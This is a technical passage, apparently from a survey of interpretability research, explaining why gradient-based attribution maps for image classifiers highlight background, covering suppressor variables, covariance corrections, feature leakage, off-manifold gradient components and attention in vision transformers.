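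The derivation also applies to neurons wherever the rest of the network is linear, as it is after the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. Suppose one channel responds to both a bird and glare, and another responds to glare alone. The best weight for the glare channel is then negative, and it can be large. But an earlier layer may already have removed the glare, and training does not always find the best weights, so the derivation shows that suppressor neurons can exist but not how common they are in trained networks.

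### Correcting the weights with the data covariance

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models in 2014, in work on brain imaging. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-pixel example, the variance of pixel 1 is 2 (1 from the class and 1 from the noise), the variance of pixel 2 is 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0.4:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

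The background pixel's score is now zero for any noise sizes and any correlation, because the second entry is always $c s_1 s_2 - s_2^2 \cdot c s_1/s_2 = 0$. Each corrected score is the covariance between a pixel and the classifier's output. The classifier subtracts everything that pixel 2 could predict about the noise, so its output is uncorrelated with pixel 2.

The correction needs the data because one cannot tell from the weights alone whether a pixel is a suppressor. Suppose instead that the two noise terms were independent and that pixel 2 averaged −0.4 in one class and +0.4 in the other. The background would then be informative, but the best weights would still be $(1, -1.6)$, so the gradient would be the same. Wilming and colleagues found three other scores that are zero for the suppressor, and all of them also use training-data statistics.

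However, the corrected scores can also mark pixels that the classifier does not use. For example, if a third pixel equals the class plus independent noise and the classifier gives it a weight of zero, its covariance with the output is still 1, so it would score almost as high as the object pixel. A pixel can therefore have a high corrected score because it varies with the output, even if changing it would never change the output.

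### Suppressors in trained networks

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested whether suppressors mislead attribution methods in trained networks. They made greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing one or two tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris. There were four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left indicates one class, and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
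- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they multiply the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving shapes:** a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes always appear, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each task used three types of background: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs from ImageNet. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the background cannot help the model. Smoothed noise is white noise that has been strongly blurred, so nearby pixels are similar. A pixel just outside the shape then shares noise with the pixels inside it and can act as a suppressor, as in the two-pixel case.

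The accuracies suggest that the networks cancelled noise. On the linear task, the classifiers were 88% to 90% accurate with white noise, where the shape made up 3% of the mixture, and at least 99.9% accurate with smoothed noise, where the shape made up only 2%. The noise had the same overall strength in both cases, but smoothed noise is much easier to predict from neighbouring pixels.

Clark and colleagues then applied 16 attribution methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, to a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They used only images that the classifiers labelled correctly. Their measures included the share of the total attribution that fell on the shape and how far the attribution would have to move to match the shape.

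In most cases the methods did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. The largest drop was in the share of attribution that fell on the shape in the moving-shapes task. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that did not use the classifier beat nearly all the methods on both the moving-shapes and XOR tasks. Sharp-edged shapes on a blurry background are ideal for an edge detector, so this result is stronger evidence that the attribution methods did poorly than that edge detection is useful.

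No method was best in every test, and networks with similar accuracy could have very different maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the covariance correction to deep networks, did well on the linear task but worse when the shape moved, probably because they learn a pattern for fixed positions.

Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shape to keep every task solvable, and in three of the four tasks the shape was fainter in the smoothed images. This weakens the comparison between the two kinds of noise, because some of the drop could come from the fainter shape.

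Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, ran a test without this problem. On 8-by-8-pixel versions of the XOR images, they kept the shape at the same strength and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every existing method they tested got worse as the share of smoothed noise rose. This is good evidence that correlated background itself draws attribution away from the object.

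### PatternLocal

The one method whose scores stayed stable in that test was PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues introduced to extend the covariance correction to non-linear models. The correction needs a single set of weights, but the gradient of a non-linear network changes from image to image. PatternLocal therefore works on one image at a time:

1. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around the image, usually with LIME, and takes its weights $w$.
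2. It collects the training images and gives more weight to those that resemble the image.
3. It computes the linear model's output, $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$, for each training image.
4. It scores each pixel or region by how much it varies with that output.

With a common form of regularisation, the scores are

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar images. The output in step 3 comes from the model that imitates the network, not from the true labels, since the aim is to explain the network.

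A small example shows how a suppressor can affect a non-linear classifier. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class, which is positive when they have the same sign. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. A perfect classifier can use the sign of

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The gradient of $f$ is $s_2$ for the first input, $s_1$ for the second and $s_1 - s_2$ for the suppressor $x_3$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, these gradients are −1, 1 and 2. The suppressor has the largest gradient in magnitude whenever the signals have opposite signs, as they do in every image in the negative class.

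PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero because $x_3$ has zero covariance with the linear model's output. That calculation uses the covariance of the whole data set, so it holds only if step 2 includes a wide range of images. If step 2 counts only images very close to the original, they scatter about equally in all directions, so their covariance matrix has almost no effect on the ranking and the scores return to the uncorrected weights. Including a wider range of images lets the correction work, but makes the explanation less specific to the original image.

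On the full-size XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal beat the other methods on the XOR and moving-shapes tasks, except that edge detectors did as well or better when shapes moved over smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to match the true location of the shapes on validation images. This favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune, over the plain gradient, which had none. Such tuning would not be possible with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

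Results on more realistic images were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the task was to tell round lesions from irregular ones. They measured how far each method's attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than integrated gradients (0.101) and the plain gradient (0.124).

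When only regions with scores above 0.9 were counted, PatternLocal had the best distance, at 0.102, while the gradient methods scored between 0.158 and 0.171. But 83% of PatternLocal's remaining attribution lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely between scans. PatternLocal scored whole regions of the scan at a time, which limited how closely its attribution could match a lesion's shape.

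PatternLocal also requires aligned images, such as brain scans, where the same position shows roughly the same thing in each image. Photographs of animals in different places and poses don't meet this condition. So far, the correction for suppressors works well in linear models and some controlled non-linear tasks, but not for everyday photographs.

### Feature leakage

Background can also receive a large gradient when there is no noise to cancel. In the three-neuron network, the inactive neuron $c$ had the largest slope, and background pixels can have large slopes too. If dogs appear in the left half of some photographs and the right half of others, a network needs to respond to dogs on either side. When the dog is on the left, the score may still be sensitive to dog-like changes in the background on the right.

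*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) named this effect feature leakage. An image's gradient marks places where class evidence appears in other images but not in that one. The paper demonstrated the effect with BlockMNIST, a data set in which each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

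A fully connected network and a ResNet-18 both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of both networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

To test whether the changing position was the cause, Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, so the networks had learned to detect digits only in the top block. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. They also ruled out leftover effects of the random initial weights, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

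Integrated gradients and four other attribution methods also highlighted the null block. One of them was occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image and measures the change in the class score. Covering part of the null block must therefore have changed the score, though rarely enough to change the prediction, and this complicates the claim that the networks ignored the block. A partly covered null block may look more like a digit than a complete or empty one does.

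#### DiffROAR

BlockMNIST is artificial, so Shah and colleagues also developed a test for ordinary image collections, where nobody knows which pixels matter. The test, DiffROAR, first trains a network and ranks the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. It then makes two copies of the data set. One keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. A new network with the same design trains on each copy, and the result is the difference in accuracy:

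$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{top}\ k} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{bottom}\ k}$$

A positive result means pixels with large gradients carry more class information than pixels with small gradients. A random ranking would score zero on average. The test uses newly trained networks, since the original might fail on the altered images simply because they are unusual.

The results for normally trained networks varied by data set. A fully connected network had positive scores on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking did no better than a random one. ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

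By contrast, networks had positive scores on all four data sets after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes by training it on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible. Training against larger changes raised the scores further. In three other convolutional designs, keeping 20% of the pixels gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after normal training and about 15 after adversarial training. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. Adversarial training made gradients clearer but made networks less accurate on unaltered photographs.

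DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. It also measures how informative pixels are, not whether they belong to the object or the background. The negative scores on photographs are consistent with feature leakage but don't rule out other causes. The evidence that leakage was responsible comes from BlockMNIST.

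#### The proof

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each image has $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains a signal whose sign gives the class. The other blocks, including all of the last $d/2$, contain only weak noise. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that its least certain correct answer is as certain as possible.

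The theorem states that there is a classifier with the largest margin whose gradient, for every image, has the same size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the rest. With ten blocks, the gradient is equally large on five of them and only one of those contains the signal, so 80% of the total gradient falls on blocks that contain nothing useful.

A simple sum shows why a correct classifier can behave like this. Suppose that each block is one pixel, the signal is +1 or −1, and there is no noise. The classifier

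$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is always right, and its slope is 1 at all five positions, including the four empty ones. A classifier that ignored any value between −0.35 and 0.35 would be just as accurate, but its slope at the empty positions would be zero. Normal training gives no reason to prefer it.

Adversarial training does give such a reason. If the signal is +1 and an attacker lowers all five pixels by 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and gives the wrong answer, while the classifier that ignores small values is still right. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment with ten one-pixel blocks. A normally trained network weighted all five possible positions equally, while one trained against changes of up to 0.35 marked only the true signal.

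The theorem covers only very weak noise and one type of network, and it shows that at least one classifier with the largest margin leaks, not that all of them do. It predicts that leakage affects only places where the class evidence sometimes appears. In photographs, objects can appear almost anywhere, so leakage can affect most of the background.

Background can also receive large gradients in hidden layers. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, each channel's gradient is the same at every position, so a channel that detects beaks has as large a gradient over water as over the beak. Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes the score over water, where the channel is inactive, as it did for neuron $c$. This doesn't work as well for pixels, since an empty part of the scene rarely has pixel values of zero. It also doesn't remove the score of a suppressor neuron, because that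 neuron is active.

### Is marking a suppressor a mistake?

A serious objection to treating attribution to suppressors as an error is that the model does use them. In the two-pixel example, the classifier's accuracy falls by 11 percentage points without the background pixel. A heatmap that left this pixel out would misrepresent how the classifier works. It would also hide a weakness. If a new camera made the two noise terms independent, the same classifier would be only 78% accurate, worse than if it had never used the background.

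In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish two senses in which a feature can be important. It can affect the model's output, or it can be statistically associated with the class. They accept that suppressors are important in the first sense, but not in the second. They argue that attribution methods should mark only features associated with the class, because people tend to read the maps as showing that association.

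Their example is a medical test for a disease that is equally common in both sexes. The blood marker for the disease has a different normal level in men and women, so a model can diagnose more accurately if it adjusts for sex. A doctor who sees that sex is important to the model may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. This is a good reason to label attribution maps carefully, but the attribution itself is not wrong, because the model does use sex to make its diagnosis.

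The definition based on association also fails when features matter only in combination. In the XOR task, a pixel inside the T is lighter than the background as often as it is darker, in both classes. On its own, it is no more associated with the class than a background pixel, so the definition would exclude the object. XAI-TRIS avoids this by using knowledge of how the images were made to count the shape's pixels as important. But a suppressor is also informative in combination with other pixels, and a real photograph has no design record to distinguish suppressors from object pixels.

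Whether a suppressor neuron is a false positive therefore depends on why someone is selecting neurons. Selecting a neuron that responds to glare is a mistake if the researcher wants neurons that detect a bird, but correct if they want neurons that change the prediction when switched off. The objection does not apply to feature leakage in the same way, because erasing the null block in BlockMNIST almost never changed the prediction. The gradient at the null block is correct as a slope, but it does not explain why the network classified the image as it did.

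Ablation can therefore help to distinguish leakage from suppression, but not a suppressor from background that predicts the class. Deleting the background pixel reduces accuracy to 84% in both data sets that share the weights $(1, -1.6)$. To distinguish a suppressor from predictive background, a researcher has to check how the pixel or neuron varies with the class, both on its own and together with the object.

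## Gradient components that point off the data manifold

Suppressors and feature leakage both come from patterns in the training images, but a gradient can also be large in directions along which those images never vary. Its components in those directions may be mostly left over from the network's initial random weights.

### The tangent part and the remainder

At any point on the data manifold, the tangent space is the set of directions in which a tiny step stays on the manifold. For a curled sheet of paper, it is the flat plane that touches the sheet at that point. Any gradient $g$ splits into two perpendicular parts:

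$$g = Pg + (I - P)g$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the tangent space, so $Pg$ is the tangent part of the gradient $g$, and the remainder, $(I-P)g$, is the off-manifold component. If two networks give the same output for every real image, their gradients have the same tangent part, because a small step along the manifold changes both outputs equally. Their off-manifold components can still differ by any amount.

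For example, suppose images have two pixels and the second is always black, so $x_2 = 0$. The functions $f = x_1$ and $f = x_1 + 100x_2$ give identical predictions for every image, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$. A heatmap for the second function would mark $x_2$ as a hundred times as important as $x_1$, although $x_2$ has never affected a prediction. Projecting the gradients onto the tangent space, here the $x_1$ axis, gives $(1, 0)$ for both functions.

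Training on real images does not remove the difference. Gradient descent changes the weight on an input in proportion to that input's value, so the weight on $x_2$ keeps its initial value. For the same reason, someone can alter a network's gradient maps without changing its predictions on real images.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives $x_2$ a score of zero, but only because $x_2$ is always zero. If $x_2$ were always 0.5, the function $f = x_1 + 100x_2 - 50$ would also equal $x_1$ for every image, and gradient times input would give $x_2$ a score of 50. Integrated gradients would give the same score if the baseline were a black image, which lies off the manifold.

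*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a similar failure in time series models. Two models gave the same outputs on all real data, and on that data neither depended on a certain input variable. Four methods still gave that variable a nonzero score in one of the models: the plain gradient, two versions of integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input.

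Neurons can have this problem too, because their activations often rise and fall together. If two neurons always have equal activations, $a_1 = a_2$, then $f = a_1$ and $f = 51a_1 - 50a_2$ give the same output for every image. When both activations are 1, gradient times activation gives the neurons 1 and 0 in the first network, and 51 and −50 in the second. Projecting the gradient onto the only tangent direction, in which both activations rise equally, gives each neuron 0.5 in both networks.

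The projected scores therefore depend only on how the network behaves on real data. The drawback is that $a_2$ gets half the credit in the first network, which does not use it. Ablation would distinguish the two networks, since setting $a_2$ to zero leaves the first network's output unchanged and changes the second's by 50. But this creates a combination of activations that no real image produces.

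### Why the remainder can be large

Real images rarely have a pixel that never changes, but the argument holds for any direction along which the data do not vary, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version. They considered networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, in which training changes only the first layer of weights. The training images lie on a flat subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, with $\ell$ dimensions left over. If $k$ neurons are active for an image, then with high probability

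$$\|(I-P)g\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions outside the data subspace, the off-manifold component has a length of at least 0.47. Training on more images from the same subspace does not reduce this bound, because it leaves the same weights unchanged. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, under further conditions, a small step off the subspace changes the predicted class.

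Photographs nearly meet the assumption of a flat subspace. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but 216 directions capture 95% of the variance across the dataset. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so training has much less data to set the slopes along them.

The off-manifold component shrinks if training starts from smaller weights or adds a penalty on large weights. The penalty works because it gradually reduces any weight that the data do not constrain. Adding noise to the training images in the unused directions also helps, according to *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022), but it can make the network less accurate.

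*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) instead argues that training builds steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold. Training doesn't penalise a network for its outputs away from real images, and a steep slope there lets the network separate neighbouring images of different classes by bending its decision boundary only slightly. Both explanations may be right. If the data lie on a flat subspace, directions perpendicular to it get no training signal. On a curved manifold, however, a direction that points off the manifold at one image can run along it at another, so training can shape the slope in that direction.

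### Measuring the tangent part

The tangent space of real photographs is unknown, so Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, created images whose manifold they knew. They began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Here it used 10 numbers per image.
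2. They drew new sets of 10 numbers at random and ran the second half of the network, the decoder, to turn each set into an image of 32 by 32 pixels.
3. They labelled the new images with a classifier that had learned the original labels.
4. They computed how each image changes when each of its 10 numbers changes slightly. These 10 directions span the tangent space.
5. They trained a new classifier on the generated images and computed its attributions.

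This procedure needs an autoencoder that produces good images from few numbers, which is hard for photographs. For CIFAR-10, a collection of chest X-rays and a collection of retinal photographs, Bordt and colleagues passed the real images through an autoencoder and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. The tangent spaces for all three collections are estimates.

Their measure is the length of the tangent part divided by the length of the whole attribution, $\|PE\| / \|E\|$ for an attribution $E$. It ranges from 0 to 1. For a $k$-dimensional manifold in a $d$-dimensional space, a random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so an attribution has to score higher than that to show any relation to the data.

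| Images | Attribution | Average tangent fraction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits | Gradient | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Generated digits | Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Generated digits | Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (user study images) | Gradient | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (user study images) | Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the gradient. A gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.31 therefore has only about 10% of its squared length in the tangent space. The gradients are related to the data, but they point mostly off the manifold.

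Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had higher fractions than the plain gradient on all six data sets. Gradient times input had the highest fraction on the generated digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on both medical collections and on a set of handwritten letters and digits. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds dimensions to the input space but not to the manifold, the fraction fell for every method.

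*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) similarly found that the gradients of a classifier's training loss were often poorly aligned with the tangent space of an image generator.

#### What the two parts look like

On the digits, the tangent part of an attribution formed recognisable strokes. For a 3, it gave negative scores where extra ink would have completed an 8. The off-manifold part consisted of scattered positive and negative spots.

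Thirty students, most with no experience of machine learning, compared pairs of maps in three tasks. They could also answer that the two maps were similar.

- **Object highlighting:** for CIFAR-10 images, students chose the gradient 36 times and gradient times input 217 times out of 300.
- **Tangent part against remainder:** they judged the tangent part more structured 580 times out of 600 and never chose the remainder.
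- **Two attributions of the same digit:** they judged the one with the higher tangent fraction more structured 315 times and the other 143 times out of 600. The average fractions were 0.38 and 0.32.

The study is good evidence that people see more structure in tangent parts, but it provides little evidence about whether those maps describe the classifier correctly. The 300 choices in the first task came from a pool of only 15 cases. Gradient times input also has an advantage independent of the network, because multiplying by the image copies some of the image's structure into the map.

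In one CIFAR-10 picture of a frog, gradient times input marked a central region covering the whole animal, while the other maps seemed to mark only parts of the frog and some of the background. This fits the idea that off-manifold components draw attribution away from the object, but it is a single picture. The paper's plotting code also blurs the highest scores before drawing them, so the maps show position only roughly.

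Bordt and colleagues measured how much of each attribution lies off the manifold, but not where in the picture the off-manifold part falls. If that part were spread evenly, most of it would land on the background whenever the object fills less than half the picture. Shamir and colleagues altered the predicted class of CIFAR-10 pictures by making small changes to them. When they restricted the changes to off-manifold directions, they saw low-level noise around the object's general area. Off-manifold components therefore make heatmaps noisy, but nobody has shown that they consistently favour the background.

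#### Alignment without the classifier

A high tangent fraction does not make an attribution correct. A random direction within the tangent space has a perfect score and looks structured, but is unrelated to the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

One of their own tests illustrates the problem. They ranked the pixels in each digit image by how close the direction of changing that pixel alone was to the tangent space, without using the classifier. They then removed the top-ranked pixels, trained new classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. This ranking did better on the test than that of any attribution method. The ranking works for digits because almost everything that varies in the image belongs to the digit. They note that it would fail for images that also contain objects irrelevant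 to the class.

### Accuracy does not guarantee alignment

Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier with no errors can still have gradients that point off the manifold. Their proof uses images that lie on a closed curve. A simplified version is a square loop with two horizontal sides, running from $x_1 = -0.5$ to $x_1 = 0.5$, and two vertical sides. The class is the sign of $x_1$, and no images lie very close to $x_1 = 0$.

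The largest-margin classifier makes no errors and depends only on $x_1$, so its gradient points along the $x_1$ axis for every image. On the horizontal sides, this direction runs along the loop, so the whole gradient lies in the tangent space. On the vertical sides, the gradient is perpendicular to the tangent space. By the theorem, in any number of dimensions above one, some data set and largest-margin classifier have fully aligned gradients for more than 49% of images and fully misaligned gradients for more than 49%.

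This example also shows that off-manifold gradients can be meaningful. On a vertical side, any change in $x_1$ leaves the loop, but $x_1$ still determines the class, so the gradient correctly identifies the feature that separates the classes across the data set. In the earlier example, $x_2$ was constant for every image and could not separate the classes. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the tangent space at one image, so projecting onto it can remove useful information along with the noise.

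In the experiments on digits, the tangent fraction began at the level of a random vector, rose quickly in the first steps of training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. The decline is consistent with the view of Shamir and colleagues that networks use off-manifold slopes to fit the labels, although their account doesn't obviously predict the early rise.

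### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explained why adversarial training and similar methods align gradients. They first showed that alignment is the same thing as a form of robustness. If we add a tiny random vector $u$ to an image, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$. The average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|g\|^2$. If we keep only the off-manifold part of $u$, it is $\sigma^2 \|(I-P)g\|^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

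$$\rho = \frac{\|(I-P)g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The $\rho$ on the left is the share of the network's noise sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. A network therefore has gradients along the manifold exactly when it is much less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise in general. The equation is exact only in the limit of very small noise. For the digit classifiers, the tangent fractions of 0.31 and 0.68 correspond to $\rho$ values of about 0.90 and 0.54.

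Robust training methods penalise sensitivity in every direction, but they reduce the off-manifold part of the gradient more than the part tangent to the manifold. This is because a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell real images apart, so penalising the tangent part conflicts with accuracy in a way that reducing the off-manifold part does not.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to random off-manifold changes than to changes of the same size along the manifold. Strengthening the penalty reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

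The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths. The researchers judged this by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which small changes make a picture more realistic. The results were consistent across three training methods. Experiments support the explanation of why robust training favours off-manifold directions, but it has not been proven.

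Networks can also be trained for alignment directly. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, added the ratio $\|g\| / \|Pg\|$ to the training loss, which made their networks harder to fool with small changes to the input. They could compute $P$ because they had first projected the MNIST digits onto a known subspace. This projection lost some information, and an ordinary network reached only 92% accuracy on the projected digits as a result.

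### The data manifold and the signal manifold

A gradient that lies along the data manifold can still highlight the background, because backgrounds vary in real photographs. Grass can be lighter or darker, and a wall can be red or blue. These changes turn one plausible photograph into another, so they belong to the tangent space.

Suppose the earlier example has a third pixel, so that $x_1$ is the object, $x_2$ is always zero and $x_3$ is a background pixel that varies freely. The function $f = x_1 + 100x_2 + 2x_3$ has the gradient $(1, 100, 2)$. Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold gives $(1, 0, 2)$, which removes the meaningless score of 100 but still scores the background twice as high as the object.

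Shamir and colleagues saw this in a CIFAR-10 picture of a plane on the ground. They computed a small change that made a classifier label the plane a ship, then kept only the part that lay along the manifold. This part tinted the grass blue, like the sea.

Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the data manifold from a smaller signal manifold. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the rest of the image independent of the class. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold contains only the variation in the signal.

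They then argue that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold. Such a classifier knows the true probability $p(x \mid y)$ of each image $x$ given each class $y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

The sum is a weighted average over the classes. If the background entries of $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ are the same for every class $j$, the average equals the first term for those entries, so the two cancel and the background gradient is zero.

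But the terms do not always cancel when the background is a distractor. In the two-pixel suppressor example, the background is a distractor, but it is correlated with the noise in the object, so the terms do not cancel and the best classifier gives the background the larger gradient. The terms do cancel if the background is independent of the class and also independent of the object within each class. This condition excludes suppressors such as shared lighting.

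An experiment by Srinivas and colleagues supports the result where this condition holds. They placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. The letter was the same in every image, so it could not help the network cancel noise in the digit.

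The distinction may not help for many photograph collections. When the classes are many and varied, the background is usually informative, as in a collection that mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space. The whole image is then signal, and even the best classifier's gradient would mark the background. Srinivas and colleagues accept that gradients cannot single out the object in such cases.

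Projection onto the data manifold therefore leaves two of the causes of background attribution in place, namely suppressors and background that predicts the class. In the two-pixel example, the images fill the whole plane, so projection changes nothing. Projection may reduce feature leakage, because an empty lawn with faint traces of a dog is not usually a plausible photograph, but none of these experiments tested that.

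### Hidden layers

The same split applies to a hidden layer's activations, where it directly affects which neurons are chosen. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, point out that each training step changes the weights leading out of a layer by multiples of that layer's activations. The learned part of the layer's gradient therefore lies in the span of past activations, while the rest comes from the random initial weights. As a result, pushing activations along the raw gradient can move them in directions that no image produces.

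Kang and colleagues found that training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 partly aligned its gradients with the main directions of variation in the activations. Directions along which the activations varied little still accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the gradients, much more than their share of the variation in the activations. The researchers used one set of directions for the whole data set, so their measurement does not give the tangent fraction at individual images.

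Removing the off-manifold component does not always improve hidden-layer attributions. *How to track your tangent space* tested this in language models. The study used a method that averages the matrix of gradients from a hidden layer to the last layer over many inputs, then uses the average to translate hidden activations into words. Projecting each matrix onto the tangent space before averaging made the translations substantially worse, even though the paper proves that a network's behaviour on real data does not determine the off-manifold part of the average.

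The main reason seems to be that the tangent space's orientation changes from one input to the next. In later layers, the tangent parts of the gradients pointed in different directions for different inputs and partly cancelled out in the average. The off-manifold parts cancelled less and carried useful information, probably because training had shaped them indirectly. This result concerns averages, so it does not show that projection harms the gradient for a single input. Projection could still harm neuron selection, where researchers often average scores over many inputs before ranking neurons.

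Estimating the tangent space of a hidden layer is also difficult. The study compared two methods on a small network whose structure was known. The first used the nearest neighbours of each activation, and its estimates were noisy because some neighbours belonged to other parts of the manifold. The second carried the tangent space of the inputs forward through the network's derivatives and recovered the correct directions almost perfectly. For an image classifier, the second method would need the tangent space of the photographs, which researchers can only estimate.

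## Object information carried by background patches in vision transformers

Suppressors, feature leakage and off-manifold components can all give background a high gradient score. In a vision transformer, even a neuron with a correct score can be mistaken for a background neuron. This happens because researchers usually label a neuron by the patches where it is most active, and the model can store information about a dog in the token for a patch of lawn.

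### How attention moves information

Many vision transformers add a class token to the patch tokens. This extra vector corresponds to no part of the image, and the network uses it to represent the whole image. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

For the attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and converts the results into weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The update is

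$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $h_i$ is the token and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights and values, and adds their results together.

If the attention weight from the lawn token to the dog token is 0.4, the dog's value vector receives 40% of the total weight in the lawn token's update. The attention formula does not include the distance between the two patches, so this can happen in one layer even if they are at opposite corners of the picture. A convolutional filter, by contrast, combines only neighbouring positions. The lawn token keeps its place in the grid after the update, so its activations still appear on the lawn in a heatmap.

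### High-norm tokens and registers

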